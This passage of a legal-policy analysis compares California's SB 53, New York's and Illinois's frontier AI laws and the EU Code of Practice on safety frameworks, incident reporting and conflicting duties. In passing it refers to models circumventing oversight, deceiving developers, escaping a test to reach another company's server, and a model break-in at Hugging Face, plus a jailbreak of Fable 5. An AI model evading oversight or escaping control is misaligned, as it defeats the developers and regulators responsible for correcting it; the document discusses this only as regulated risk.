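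SB 53's wording on internal use is the clearest case of borrowing from the California Report. The California Report said that advanced AI systems might develop deceptive behaviour, "including circumventing oversight mechanisms designed to ensure their safety", and that policies on internal deployment are common for other high-risk technologies. SB 53 requires a framework to cover internal use, including risks from a model "circumventing oversight mechanisms".

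The July version of SB 53 went further and required developers to publish their assessments of these risks. Phillips-Robins and Singer pointed out that no major developer did this at the time, so the provision did not just codify company practice. It also differed from the EU Code, which treats internal use as part of a general decision about whether to proceed with a model. The September amendments replaced publication with the confidential summaries that developers now send to Cal OES. New York and Illinois copied this compromise.

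### Loss of control as an incident

The California Report listed "AI-enabled hacking or biological attacks, and loss of control" among the risks for which evidence was growing. SB 53's findings name the same three dangers in the same order. The EU Code's list of reportable incidents has no separate category for loss of control, although a model copying out its own weights would count as a cybersecurity breach.

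SB 1047 is a closer precedent. It would have required developers to report certain events that "demonstrably" increased the risk of critical harm, including a model acting on its own without a user's request. SB 53's clause on deception similarly requires that the model's conduct "demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk".

The changes to SB 53 after the EU Code appeared are more revealing than any single phrase:

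| Event | SB 53 in early July 2025 | SB 53 as signed | EU Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Theft of model weights | Reportable in every case | Reportable only if someone dies or suffers bodily injury | Reportable as a serious cybersecurity breach |
| Loss of control | Reportable after death, injury or financial damage | Reportable only after death or bodily injury | Depends on the harm |
| Deception of the developer outside a test | Reportable in every case | Reportable only if it demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk | No separate category |

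California's initial position on stolen weights was close to the EU's, but the state moved away from it after the final Code was published. According to the committee's September analysis, the amendments addressed opponents' concerns.

The early July text, which preceded the narrowing, would probably have required OpenAI to report the Hugging Face break-in as a loss of control, whether or not the models had been deceptive. That text set no minimum for financial damage, and the break-in apparently caused some.

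### Where European wording does appear

SB 53's definition of a foundation model includes the phrases "designed for generality of output" and "a wide range of distinctive tasks". The European Parliament used almost identical language in its June 2023 negotiating position on the AI Act. The resemblance is too close to be a coincidence, especially since "distinctive" is an unusual word to choose independently. The EU later dropped this definition in favour of "general-purpose AI model", so California's law contains European wording that the AI Act does not. The idea is older and came from the United States, where Stanford researchers, including Rishi Bommasani, introduced the term "foundation model" in 2021.

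SB 53 and the AI Act both define AI partly by its ability to work out how to produce results that affect "physical or virtual environments". Both definitions follow one from the OECD, an international organisation, so the similarity does not show that either legislature copied the other.

The AI Act also influenced the debate over which models to cover. The California Report cited the Act as an example of flexible regulation, because the Commission can consider a model's capabilities and number of users as well as its compute. In this context, the Assembly committee wrote that SB 53 drew inspiration from the Act, SB 1047 and the report. SB 53's July text accordingly let the Attorney General update the definition of a covered developer by regulation. In September, legislators replaced that power with yearly recommendations from the Department of Technology, which removed much of the flexibility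 the committee had praised.

The July amendments added the other test for coverage, a revenue threshold of $100 million. The committee took this threshold from a proposal Anthropic had published that month, and legislators later raised it to $500 million. They used a revenue test even though the California Report cautioned against thresholds based on developer size, and the EU has no such test.

### What the drafters said

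Senator Scott Wiener's press release of 9 July 2025, *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure*, credits the California Report and the Seoul commitments. He presented SB 53 as a way to turn companies' voluntary promises into law so that all companies would compete on equal terms. The Legislature's findings in the final text of the bill also credit the governor's experts and describe published frameworks as an industry best practice.

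These statements are useful but not conclusive. Newsom had vetoed Wiener's previous bill, so Wiener had good reason to emphasise the governor's report. He also had little to gain from telling Californian companies that their new law came from the EU. But the wording of the provisions on internal use and loss of control supports his account, and he could not have invented those similarities later.

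### Three explanations for the similarity

The "Brussels effect" is the legal scholar Anu Bradford's term for the spread of EU rules to other countries because the European market is so large. A global company may apply the EU's rules everywhere because running two systems is expensive. It then has less reason to oppose similar laws elsewhere, and may even want its domestic rivals to bear the same costs.

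This might have made SB 53 easier to accept, since the AI Act's duties for general-purpose models began to apply in August 2025. But Anthropic said it supported the bill because SB 53 would "formalize practices" that it and many competitors already followed, citing its own Responsible Scaling Policy as an example. Several trade associations still opposed the bill. The Brussels effect could therefore partly explain the companies' willingness to comply, but not provisions that California wrote before the final Code existed.

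CSIS offers a second explanation, which it calls coevolution. The same people and organisations worked on both sides of the Atlantic between 2023 and 2025, so similar ideas appeared in several places at once. Yoshua Bengio, a leading AI researcher, supported SB 1047 and then chaired the EU Code's working group on technical risk mitigation. Bommasani co-wrote the California Report and was a vice-chair of the Code's working group on transparency. Many of the same civil society groups took part in both processes, some funded by the same philanthropists, and the same few companies commented on the drafts.

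This fits the evidence better than one-way copying, and it allows for influence in the opposite direction, since Bengio could have taken ideas from the Californian debate to Brussels. But overlapping membership shows only that people had the chance to pass on ideas, and CSIS does not trace any particular clause to either man. CSIS also wants the federal government to build on the state laws rather than regard them as imported European rules, so its conclusion suits its policy argument. The similarities in wording are better evidence because they do not depend on CSIS's interpretation.

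The third explanation is that the EU and California both codified what leading companies already did. CSIS cites a 2025 report from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, a University of Oxford research group. The researchers compared several companies' published frameworks with the EU Code's safety and security measures and found a great deal of agreement.

That finding weakens the case for borrowing from the Code. If the Code and the companies' documents mostly agree, a clause in SB 53 that resembles one will usually resemble the other too. The best evidence comes from points on which they differed:

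| Subject | EU Code | Leading companies in mid-2025 | SB 53 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety framework | Sent to the AI Office; public summary only if necessary | Often published | Published |
| Report on a new model | Sent to the AI Office | Usually published, with varying detail | Published |
| External evaluation | Normally required | Varied | Disclosure of any use |
| Internal-use assessments | No duty to publish | Not published | Confidential summary to Cal OES |

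SB 53 follows company practice on publication, its central requirement, and leaves external evaluation to the developer. If California had copied the EU Code, it would more likely have created a confidential filing system with compulsory evaluators. Companies had no general duty to report incidents to the state or send it summaries of internal-use risks, so those parts of the law more likely came from the California Report than from company practice.

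### New York and Illinois

Newsom presented SB 53 as a blueprint for other states when he signed it, according to the Future of Privacy Forum. New York then used SB 53 to replace most of its RAISE Act. The June version of the RAISE Act had not required transparency reports, the forum notes, so New York took that requirement from California. CSIS describes a "lock-in effect", in which the least controversial version of SB 53 became the standard that later bills copied.

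Before that, California had learned from New York. The Assembly committee's July analysis compared SB 53's 15-day limit for reporting incidents with the 72 hours in the RAISE Act. SB 53's author then agreed to add the 24-hour rule for imminent dangers, which New York later adopted. The committee also cited the RAISE Act as a reason to require independent audits, which SB 53 would have introduced in 2030. The committee seems to have used an outdated text of the New York bill, because Phillips-Robins and Singer reported that same month that the bill required no audits.

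In 2026, Illinois enacted an audit requirement similar to the one California had removed from SB 53 in September 2025. The Illinois requirement's closest precedents are therefore SB 1047 and the July version of SB 53, not the EU Code, which requires no such audit.

The GW Regulatory Studies Center's *Divergence and Convergence in AI Regulation* (2026) nevertheless argues that the three state laws together move American regulation towards something comparable to the AI Act. However, its detailed comparison is between a federal bill based on the state laws and the AI Act's rules for high-risk systems. Both resemble ordinary product-safety law, and the paper concedes that general-purpose AI does not fit this pattern well. The similarity in regulatory method is real, but it does not show that Illinois legislators borrowed from the EU Code.

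## Whether compliance with one regime satisfies another

New York and Illinois copied so much of California's wording that one safety framework can serve all three states. But none of the three states accepts compliance with another state's law, or with the EU's, as compliance with its own. A developer that does the same safety work everywhere must still satisfy each authority separately.

### Federal rules that could replace state duties

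The three states do leave room for federal rules. Under the California Legislature's text of SB 53, Cal OES may designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document whose standards for incident reporting are substantially equivalent to California's, or stricter. The procedure would then be:

1. A developer tells Cal OES that it intends to comply by following the designated document.
2. To the extent that it does so, it complies with SB 53's section on incident reporting.
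3. If it fails to follow the document, it violates SB 53.
4. The arrangement ends if the developer withdraws its declaration or Cal OES revokes the designation.

Voluntary federal guidance could therefore become binding on a developer that chose this route. The developer would still have the same duties for its safety framework, transparency reports and internal-use summaries, because those duties are in a different section.

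New York's clause is also limited to incident reporting. It is better than SB 53's because the New York State Senate added a requirement that developers send the state a copy of each federal report when they file it. SB 53 has no such requirement, so Cal OES could stop hearing about the incidents it has to summarise every year.

Illinois allows a federal document to replace its entire Act, but on stricter conditions. The document must address catastrophic risk in ways substantially equivalent to the Illinois law. It must also require independent audits of large developers' risk assessments and incident reporting, according to the Illinois General Assembly's final text. The Illinois audit covers incident reporting only to the extent that the safety framework does, so on a literal reading the federal audit would have to be broader than the Illinois audit it replaced.

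The states have little to designate so far, because the United States has no federal frontier AI statute. One possible candidate is a reporting standard that a December 2025 executive order told the Federal Communications Commission to consider. The commission had not acted by July 2026, according to Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* (2026). California and New York could designate such a standard if it covered incidents well enough, but Illinois could do so only if the standard also required audits.

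### No credit for EU or sister-state compliance

These clauses refer only to federal documents. Each state law also makes its duties "cumulative" with those under other laws, meaning they apply in addition to those duties. A developer that failed to report to Cal OES could not defend itself by showing it had reported to the AI Office.

Illinois legislators considered a different approach in SB 3444, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act*, which was separate from the bill that became law. It would have protected developers from liability for critical harms, such as the death or serious injury of 100 or more people, unless they caused them intentionally or recklessly. To qualify, a developer would have had to either publish a safety protocol and a transparency report, or have a similar protocol and agree to be bound by the EU's safety and security requirements. The bill would also have accepted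 compliance with a substantially similar framework in another U.S. state.

The bill's European route required a developer to agree to the EU's requirements but did not expressly require it to follow them. A company could therefore have signed the EU Code, neglected parts of it and still claimed the protection.

Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI backed Illinois's SB3444 and Anthropic opposed it. Anthropic's Cesar Fernandez called the bill a "get-out-of-jail-free card against all liability". He objected to the liability shield, so a legislature could still adopt the recognition clauses without the shield. The Senate returned the bill to its Assignments Committee on 22 May 2026, the last action recorded on the Illinois General Assembly's *SB3444* page.

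### A Californian framework as "alternative adequate means"

Article 55 of the AI Act does not list following a foreign law among the ways to show compliance. But a provider that has not signed the EU Code, such as Meta, could offer the framework it publishes under SB 53 as evidence of "alternative adequate means" of compliance.

The provider's one good argument would be that its published framework is a firmer commitment than an internal policy that managers can ignore, because California's Attorney General can seek a penalty if a large developer breaks its framework.

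A developer can comply with SB 53 by following a weak framework, so the Commission would have to judge the framework's contents for itself, including anything the developer redacted from the public version. A framework that covers only catastrophic risk as SB 53 defines it would also leave out harmful manipulation and cyberattacks directed by people.

A framework written for California could help a provider show that it complies with the EU rules, but is unlikely to be enough alone. The provider could meet the EU's requirements, and still satisfy California's, by adding the missing risks, better tests and a procedure for reporting European incidents.

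### One developer, four sets of duties

Suppose a large developer has a model above both compute thresholds and offers it in the EU and all three states. The table shows what the developer would still have to do if it already complied fully with the EU Code or with SB 53, and what New York and Illinois would add.

| Subject | Meets the EU Code, still owes California | Meets SB 53, still owes the EU | New York adds to SB 53 | Illinois adds to SB 53 |
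|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risks | Internal use as a separate topic in the framework | Harmful manipulation, attacks that people direct, other systemic risks | Nothing | Nothing |
| Safety framework | Publication of the whole framework, with permitted redactions | Measurable tiers, acceptance criteria, delivery to the AI Office | Detailed descriptions | Nothing |
| Evaluations | Nothing | Minimum standards and, normally, external evaluators | Nothing | Nothing |
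| Model weights | Public description of security practices | Security goal and listed protections | Detailed description | Nothing |
| New model | Public transparency report | Model report to the AI Office before release | Nothing | Machine-readable summaries |
| Internal use | Summary to Cal OES, normally every three months | No separate filing | Summary to its own office | Summary to its own agency |
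| Incidents | Report within 15 days, or 24 hours for imminent danger | More kinds of event, deadlines from 2 days, follow-up reports | Report within 72 hours | Report to two authorities within 72 hours |
| Employees | Notice of Californian rights, anonymous channel, monthly updates | Yearly notice of whistleblower policy to all workers | Nothing | Notice of Illinois rights |
| Compliance audit | Nothing | Nothing | Nothing | Yearly, from 2028 |
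| Registration | Nothing | Notification to the Commission | Disclosure statement, share of the regulator's costs | Same, with yearly renewal |

A developer that follows the EU Code mostly has to write and file documents to comply with California's SB 53. It has already assessed its model's risks, so it can summarise the results in a transparency report.

Some of the remaining work is more substantial. The developer must explain how it manages the risk that a model used in-house will circumvent oversight, and must check its models for reportable deception.

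Going from SB 53 compliance to EU Code compliance takes more work than the reverse. SB 53 sets no minimum quality for tests, so a company with an ambitious framework may already do most of what the Code requires, while another might have to build a testing programme almost from nothing. Both would have to assess harmful manipulation, which needs different tests and experts from biology or hacking.

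The EU Code could also delay a launch. Suppose the developer finishes training and wants to release the model two weeks later. Under SB 53, it can publish its transparency report on the day of release. The EU Code suggests 20 business days, or four weeks, for an evaluation, and the developer must give the AI Office its model report before putting the model on the market. The developer could keep its release date only if testers started on an earlier version or if it could justify shorter tests.

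The AI Act also requires a copyright policy and a summary of training data, which SB 53 does not. The official digest of SB 53 describes a separate Californian law that requires developers of generative AI to post documentation about their training data, so they may already have done some of the work for the summary.

New York and Illinois add little safety work for a developer that already complies in California. The developer needs to prepare most for their incident-reporting deadlines. In Illinois, the 72-hour deadline runs from when the developer learns enough to reasonably believe that a critical safety incident has occurred. New York's text refers both to that moment and to a determination that an incident has occurred. It would be safer to count from whichever comes first, though a developer might argue that it can wait for the determination.

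Attorneys general in California and New York could use a published Illinois audit report as a starting point for their own cases if the auditor found that a developer had not followed its framework and the developer used the same framework in their states.

### Following the strictest rule everywhere

Crowell & Moring advises developers to build a single programme for all three states and design their incident response around the shortest deadline. The firm attributes the 24-hour deadline for imminent dangers to Illinois, but all three state laws contain it.

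A developer can use the same short account as its first incident report under several regimes. Suppose it learns at 9 a.m. on Monday that it has lost control of a model, that the model has seriously disrupted a power grid and killed three people, and that more lives are in danger. It must alert an appropriate authority by Tuesday morning, the AI Office by Wednesday, and New York and Illinois by Thursday morning. California allows 15 days for the report to Cal OES. The developer can meet all of these deadlines by sending the account to all of these authorities by Tuesday morning. It would still owe the AI Office follow-up reports.

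The strategy also works for the level of detail in a framework. A description detailed enough for New York will satisfy California and Illinois.

A developer has to check every event against both the EU's and the states' definitions of a reportable incident, because each covers events that the other does not. A death that follows from wrong medical advice may be reportable only in the EU, while deception that raises catastrophic risk but hurts nobody may be reportable only in the states.

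A developer could try to avoid this by reporting every event to every authority. But SB 53 exempts "a report of a critical safety incident" from public records requests, and a report about a lesser event might not qualify. Another exemption, such as one for trade secrets, might apply, but a developer that reported too much would be less certain that its report would stay confidential.

One organisation could perhaps serve as both the EU Code's external evaluator and the Illinois auditor if it had the skills and met both sets of independence rules, but it would still have to do the evaluation and the audit separately.

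Published promises are the hardest part to reconcile. A signatory can explain to the AI Office why an evaluation took less than the suggested 20 business days, but if it promises 20 days in its Californian framework, any shorter evaluation violates SB 53. A cautious company therefore has reason to run the longer evaluations everywhere but promise less in public, which helps safety but tells the public less about its practices.

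OpenAI's documents are consistent with this incentive. Its *Frontier Governance Framework* serves as both its SB 53 framework and the public summary of its EU framework. The company describes it as "designed to meet the baseline legal requirements" of frontier AI laws. When it published the document in May, OpenAI (2026) said that its older Preparedness Framework remained the foundation of its safety work and included internal practices beyond what the law requires.

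The arrangement shows that one public document can serve two regimes, but not that one document is enough, because the AI Office receives a full EU framework as well as the summary. Crowell & Moring describes the governance framework as designed for the three states, but OpenAI's announcement names California's law and the EU Code.

### A de facto national standard?

Law firms disagree about whether the three state laws form a common framework. Crowell & Moring calls them "essentially a national framework", and Davis Wright Tremaine sees a common regulatory model emerging. Levi and colleagues describe an "emerging patchwork" of state laws.

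For safety frameworks and transparency reports, "national framework" is the better description. A developer can publish one framework, plus one report for each model, and people in any state can read them. California and Illinois also bar their cities and counties from adding certain frontier AI rules, so developers there don't have to plan for such rules at the local level.

The description fits the other duties less well. Incident reports go to authorities in three states, and officials elsewhere may never see them. Safety staff in California and Illinois have special rights that do not extend to colleagues in Texas. New York's office can also add requirements by rule, so the three laws could diverge without new legislation.

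OpenAI has welcomed the convergence. Lehane (2026), in *The US is advancing AI safety through state and federal action*, calls it "reverse federalism", meaning that states align their rules while the federal government works towards a national standard. OpenAI has also asked the federal government to build on the three laws. A company that operates everywhere has an interest in uniform rules, but OpenAI's willingness to use these particular laws as the model suggests it finds them tolerable.

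Critics of state regulation expect a similar result but object to it. Will Rinehart of the American Enterprise Institute told Reason that any comprehensive California AI law would probably become the national standard, because so many AI companies are based in the state and its market is so large. In the same article, Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute argued that a state experiment is no longer an experiment if it affects the whole country. His main example was a California privacy rule that he said forced companies to re-engineer their products. The frontier laws are less intrusive than that, since a developer can comply by changing its documents and procedures without building a separate model for California.

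The GW Regulatory Studies Center expects many companies to follow the strictest common standard wherever their customers are. For the three states, that would mean combining California's basic duties with New York's more detailed requirements and Illinois's audit. That standard would not include the EU's compulsory evaluations, which no state requires.

Other states may follow this pattern. CSIS lists bills in Michigan and Massachusetts among the signs of a consensus on publishing safety frameworks. The Carnegie report, which Ziosi co-wrote, says SB 53 inspired the laws in New York and Illinois and could supply evidence for federal policy, but should not be "the final chapter". AEI's report also favours the transparency model, so Rinehart's criticism is not the institute's only view. ARI considers SB 53 inadequate as a federal standard, although the Illinois audit will partly address its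 objection about verification.

### What compliance costs

Nobody appears to have published a reliable estimate of the cost of complying with all of these regimes. The laws impose one direct cost, a share of administrative expenses that large developers must pay in New York and Illinois.

Both states call this a "pro rata" share, but neither specifies whether it will divide the cost equally or by a measure such as revenue. If a state spent $5 million a year and divided it equally among five developers, each would pay $1 million, which is less than 0.2% of revenue for any company above the $500 million threshold. Illinois can also charge developers for deficits from earlier years.

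Staff, evaluators and auditors will probably cost more than these fees. But the leading companies already tested their models and published frameworks, so much of that spending would happen without the laws. A useful estimate would count only the work the laws add. For a company with a good testing programme, sending the same internal-use summary to a second state should cost very little, while the Illinois audit and any extra EU evaluations could cost much more.

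The burden could be heavier for companies that reach the frontier later and have no such programme. Crowell & Moring cites a projection of about 30 models above 10^26 operations by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030, though some of those will come from existing large developers. A start-up with less than $500 million in revenue would avoid the state fees and the audit, but it would have to pay to meet the EU's full safety duties if it offered its model there.

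## Duplicated duties and conflicting duties

A developer that must comply with several regimes can have three different problems, all of which people tend to call conflicts:

- Duplication: two rules require the same work, so the developer does it or files it twice.
- Divergence: the rules require different work, but the developer can do all of it.
- Conflict: the developer cannot obey one rule without breaking another.

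Two rules conflict if no course of action would be lawful under both. If there is one, the rules duplicate each other when the work done for one already contains everything the other requires, and diverge when it doesn't.

A conflict also requires two binding rules that apply at the same time. A developer that may lawfully decline a request has no legal conflict, even if declining would annoy a powerful government. A developer that can obey both rules by withdrawing its model from a market has no legal conflict either, although withdrawing could be very expensive.

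The duty to file internal-use summaries is duplicated across states. A large developer normally writes four summaries a year and sends each one to authorities in California, New York and Illinois, making twelve filings. The rules diverge on harmful manipulation, because the EU Code requires developers to assess it while the state laws neither require nor forbid this.

The EU and American federal pre-release schemes do not conflict either, although The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* describes American laboratories as facing two governments that demand review before release. The EU requires a report before release but not approval. The American scheme, which President Trump created by executive order in June 2026, is voluntary. Developers may offer the government a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to trusted partners, according to Reuters' *US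 lifts curbs on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models* (2026).

### Publication in the states, confidentiality in the EU

The state laws require large developers to publish their safety frameworks, while the AI Act protects the confidentiality of what they send to the AI Office. These rules do not conflict, because the European one binds the authorities and leaves companies free to publish their own documents. Under the provision reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 78*, the authorities may request only strictly necessary data, must keep it secure, and must delete it when they no longer need it. The EU Code applies the same article to whatever signatories send.

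A more serious worry is that publishing a framework could weaken the model security that the AI Act requires. For example, if a framework explains exactly which activity triggers an alert when somebody copies model weights, publishing that explanation could help a thief. But the state laws allow redactions that are necessary for cybersecurity, so the developer can send the AI Office the full text and publish a version without the alert settings. This also works under New York's law, which requires detail but allows redactions on the same grounds.

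The requirements diverge enough that the developer must prepare two versions, though much of the drafting is the same for both. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025) draws primarily on the EU Code and secondarily on SB 53, among other sources. It shows that one text can be written with both regimes in mind, but it was written for an imaginary company, so it doesn't show that either regulator would accept it.

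### Reporting before the facts are known

A developer may have to report an imminent danger within 24 hours or, under New York's rules, a critical safety incident within 72 hours, and it may understand very little by then. It might fear punishment for a false statement if the report turns out to be wrong.

The fear has some basis. Elisabetta Righini, a partner at the law firm Sidley Austin, told The Next Web that giving misleading answers is "finable on its own" in the EU, as is refusing a request. Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026) also warns that failing to provide accurate information may trigger enforcement. But both warnings mainly concern answers to the Commission's formal requests, and the Commission can fine a provider only for an intentional or negligent breach, according to Future of Life Institute's *Article 101*. The state laws' ban on misleading statements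 exempts reasonable statements made in good faith.

The EU Code's sequence of first reports, updates and final reports, summarised in Future of Life Institute's *Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025), also implies that early reports will be incomplete. For high-risk systems, the AI Act expressly allows an initial, incomplete report, as Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked 30* explains. That rule does not cover general-purpose models, but it suggests that the Act's drafters saw no contradiction between reporting quickly and reporting honestly.

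Suppose a model escapes from a test, and 20 hours later its developer knows that the model reached another company's server but not whether it copied anything. The developer could report that it has confirmed the access, is still investigating whether the model copied anything, and will send an update on Friday. That report would be accurate whatever the investigation found, whereas reporting that the model copied nothing would present a guess as a fact. The developer can therefore meet the reporting deadline without misleading anyone, so the rules do not conflict.

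A plaintiff in the United States might still use an early incident report as evidence, because the EU Code's assurance that a report is not an admission of wrongdoing does not bind American courts. According to Reuters, OpenAI and Anthropic had both filed confidentially for initial public offerings by July 2026, so their lawyers will also want incident reports to match what the companies tell investors.

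### One event with several legal labels

A developer could describe the Hugging Face break-in to the AI Office as a serious cybersecurity breach and tell Cal OES that it was not a critical safety incident. Both statements could be correct because the two laws define their terms differently. This divergence means the developer has to analyse the event twice.

A developer would be in trouble if it gave regulators in different jurisdictions inconsistent facts about the same model. Suppose OpenAI argued to EU regulators that the AI Act's research exemption covered an unreleased model because it was purely experimental. That argument would look very weak if the company's internal-use summary in California described the model as writing code for its products every day. No law would have forced OpenAI to give inconsistent accounts, so this would be a compliance failure, not a conflict between laws.

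Authorities can sometimes check what a company tells them against what it has published. Constantin reports that the Commission's first requests for information asked whether models run in environments they cannot break out of. The AI Office can compare the answers with OpenAI's and Anthropic's published accounts of their models' break-ins. European and American authorities would find it harder to compare confidential filings with each other, because each authority has its own limits on sharing them.

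Wilson Sonsini advises providers to keep their compliance documents internally consistent. A developer that files in several jurisdictions could extend this advice by keeping one dated record of the facts and attaching a separate legal analysis for each authority. When the facts change, the developer can send every authority the same correction.

### The June 2026 export directive

A true conflict would most plausibly arise if the EU demanded access to a model and the United States prohibited that access. A US directive of June 2026 nearly caused one.

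On 12 June, the Commerce Department sent Anthropic an "is-informed" letter, which notifies a company that it needs a licence for certain exports. According to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), Anthropic needed a licence before giving any foreign person, anywhere in the world, access to its Mythos and Fable models. The requirement covered Anthropic's own foreign employees in the United States. Anthropic could not separate foreign users from American ones at short notice, so it disabled Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for everyone.

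The government did not publish the letter, and the two sides explained it differently. Anthropic said in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) that it understood the concern to be a jailbreak, a way around Fable 5's safeguards. It said it had reviewed a demonstration that found a few minor, known vulnerabilities, which other public models could also find. In Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*, a senior official instead blamed the company's response to the problem and its unwillingness to address the government's concerns. Outsiders could not easily judge who was right without seeing the government's evidence.

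The legal basis was also uncertain. The letter cited a power to impose interim controls on emerging technologies and a rule against supplying foreign military intelligence. Mayer Brown considers it novel to treat a model, or remote access to one, as an export. The department had advised in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote use of cloud software was not an export. A bill then before Congress would have given the department authority over remote access, which suggests it might have lacked that authority. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the directive. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* calls the order's breadth unprecedented, although the department often sends such letters about semiconductor exports.

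| Date in 2026 | United States | European Union |
|---|---|---|
| Around 31 May | No restriction | Anthropic offers Mythos to ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency |
| 12 June | Directive takes effect; both models go offline worldwide | ENISA still has no access |
| 26 June | Commerce exempts certain trusted partners and Anthropic's foreign staff, for Mythos 5 only | No exemption for ENISA |
| 30 June | Commerce withdraws the directive | Talks with Anthropic continue |
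| 2 August | No directive in force | The Commission can now demand access to evaluate a model |
| 10 September | No directive in force | The Commission confirms that ENISA is testing Mythos 5 |

The directive lasted 18 days, according to the dates in Digital Policy Alert's *Directive to suspend access to Anthropic models Fable 5 and Mythos 5*. Anthropic said it would begin restoring access on 1 July. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that the company had agreed to detect and address security risks, work with the government on protocols for its models, and report malicious activity. He reserved the right to require a licence again if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its commitments.

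### Did the directive create a conflict?

The directive did not create conflicting duties, because the EU could not compel access at the time. The Commission's power to do so began 33 days after the directive ended. Anthropic's talks with ENISA concerned a voluntary arrangement, and ENISA does not supervise Anthropic under the AI Act. ENISA eventually received access for defensive use only.

The directive did not take existing access away from ENISA either, because the agency had only received an offer. The Next Web's *Brussels held talks with Washington over Anthropic access after Fable 5 ban* (2026) nevertheless lists it among organisations that were "cut off". Bloomberg's *Anthropic to Give Mythos to First EU Body Ahead of Wider Release* (2026) reported the offer on 1 June, and Agence Europe's *Anthropic offers ENISA access to its Mythos model* quoted an ENISA source as saying that access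 was not yet confirmed. Anthropic and ENISA were still discussing how the agency would keep the model secure.

The directive still had political consequences. The Commission warned that the controls "should not be discriminatory", according to Euronews' *US export controls on Anthropic 'should not be discriminatory,' EU Commission warns* (2026). Officials in Brussels then held talks with the White House about access. The Next Web reports that the British government asked for an exemption and learned there was "zero chance" of one.

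The directive does not account for the whole delay of about three months. Techzine's *EU cybersecurity agency gains access to Mythos 5 after a 3-month delay* describes long negotiations over the nature and scope of ENISA's access. It also reports that Mythos 5 initially remained limited to approved American organisations after 30 June, so American restrictions may have affected access for longer than 18 days. However, AFP's *EU's cybersecurity agency tests Mythos AI model after Anthropic grants access* (2026) reports that ENISA had already received OpenAI's latest models by September, so Washington was evidently not blocking all European access by then.

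A real conflict could arise now that the Commission has its powers. Suppose Commerce required a licence again after Anthropic had sold a model in Europe, and the AI Office demanded access to evaluate that model:

1. If Commerce granted a licence, Anthropic could obey both governments.
2. If Commerce refused, giving access would break American law and withholding it would break the AI Act.
3. Holding the evaluation in the United States would not help if the order again covered foreigners there.
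4. Withdrawing the model from Europe would end new sales, but the AI Office might still want to investigate earlier ones.

The Commission could perhaps avoid the conflict by appointing American experts to do the evaluation. It also has discretion over fines and might decide not to punish a company for obeying its own government. Article 78 mentions national security interests as a reason for authorities to keep information confidential, but it does not give a provider a clear right to refuse access.

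Documents could cause a similar problem. The EU Code requires signatories to send the AI Office a detailed description of a model's architecture. American export law defines controlled technology to include information necessary to develop, produce or use certain items. If Commerce applied that definition to a frontier model, the description might need a licence too.

### Federal pressure on the state laws

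The United States could remove some domestic overlaps through preemption, in which federal law displaces state law. Congress considered a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws in 2025, but the Senate voted 99 to 1 to drop it. On 11 December 2025, Trump signed Executive Order 14365. According to CSIS, the order creates an AI litigation task force to challenge state laws and outlines possible limits on federal funding for states with "onerous" AI laws. In March 2026, the White House recommended that Congress preempt such laws.

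An executive order cannot repeal a state statute. The task force would have to persuade a court that a state law violates the Constitution or conflicts with existing federal law. It could invoke the dormant Commerce Clause doctrine, which limits how much states can burden interstate trade. That argument would be stronger if the states' requirements conflicted, but a developer can comply with all three laws at once. Developers have to comply with a state law unless a court blocks it or Congress displaces it.

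The order has had more effect elsewhere. The GW Regulatory Studies Center credits it with helping to roll back or narrow legislation in Colorado, Utah and Texas. But Hochul signed the RAISE Act eight days after Trump issued the order, and Illinois enacted its law almost seven months later.

Congress has moved away from wholesale preemption, at least in its main proposals. In June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, circulated a draft that would have turned the states' approach into federal law and preempted other state law. By early December, *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026), an article in the AI policy publication Transformer, described three major proposals that would leave stronger state laws in place:

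- Trahan's FRONTIER Act, in a revised version
- Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act, which would require approval before an advanced model is released
- the SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft that would place government evaluators inside AI companies and make developers liable for some unintended actions by their models

None of these bills is law. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. Because stronger state laws would remain in force, developers could have to deal with a fourth American authority. The bills would reduce duplication only if the states accepted federal filings in place of state ones.

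### The case against a patchwork

The industry argues that companies offer the same model in every state and should not need a different legal team for each. Even similar laws have different deadlines, recipients and forms, and courts may interpret identical words differently. Supporters of federal preemption add that the resulting cost and delay could weaken the United States in its competition with China.

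Most of the added work under the three frontier laws is duplication. Sending one summary to three states is a minor administrative burden, and it would be hard to show that it slows a developer's research. States introduced about 1,200 AI bills in 2025 and enacted almost 150, according to the GW Regulatory Studies Center, but those bills cover every kind of AI regulation, and only a few concern frontier developers.

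Defenders of the state laws reply that Congress has passed no frontier AI statute to replace them, so preemption alone would leave these developers without comparable duties. They can also cite CSIS, which finds that the heaviest state proposals failed and the moderate ones became law, giving Congress a tested starting point. CSIS argues that letting state laws develop could bring a national law sooner.

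The states' argument is stronger for the laws as they stand, but the industry's is more persuasive as a prediction, because New York's office can add requirements and other states may write their own definitions. If 20 states adopted the internal-use rule, a developer would send 80 summaries a year. If those states also defined catastrophic risk differently, the developer could no longer send the same summary to all of them.

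The most disruptive American measure of 2026 was a federal one, a Commerce Department letter that took two models offline worldwide. No state law has taken a model offline. Anthropic responded that government should be able to block unsafe models, but through a transparent process set out in statute. Just Security suggests that without broader safety rules, the department may be limited to private, one-off orders. The letter is therefore a reason to pass federal legislation, but not to remove the state laws first.

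### Ways to reduce the overlap

A shared reporting form would be the simplest remedy for duplication. The main part could cover the time of the incident, the model involved, the known facts and any harm. Separate annexes could state why the incident did or did not meet each law's definition. California, New York and Illinois could adopt this form without changing what counts as an incident. The EU could use the same main part for a first report and add its own requirements for updates and root causes.

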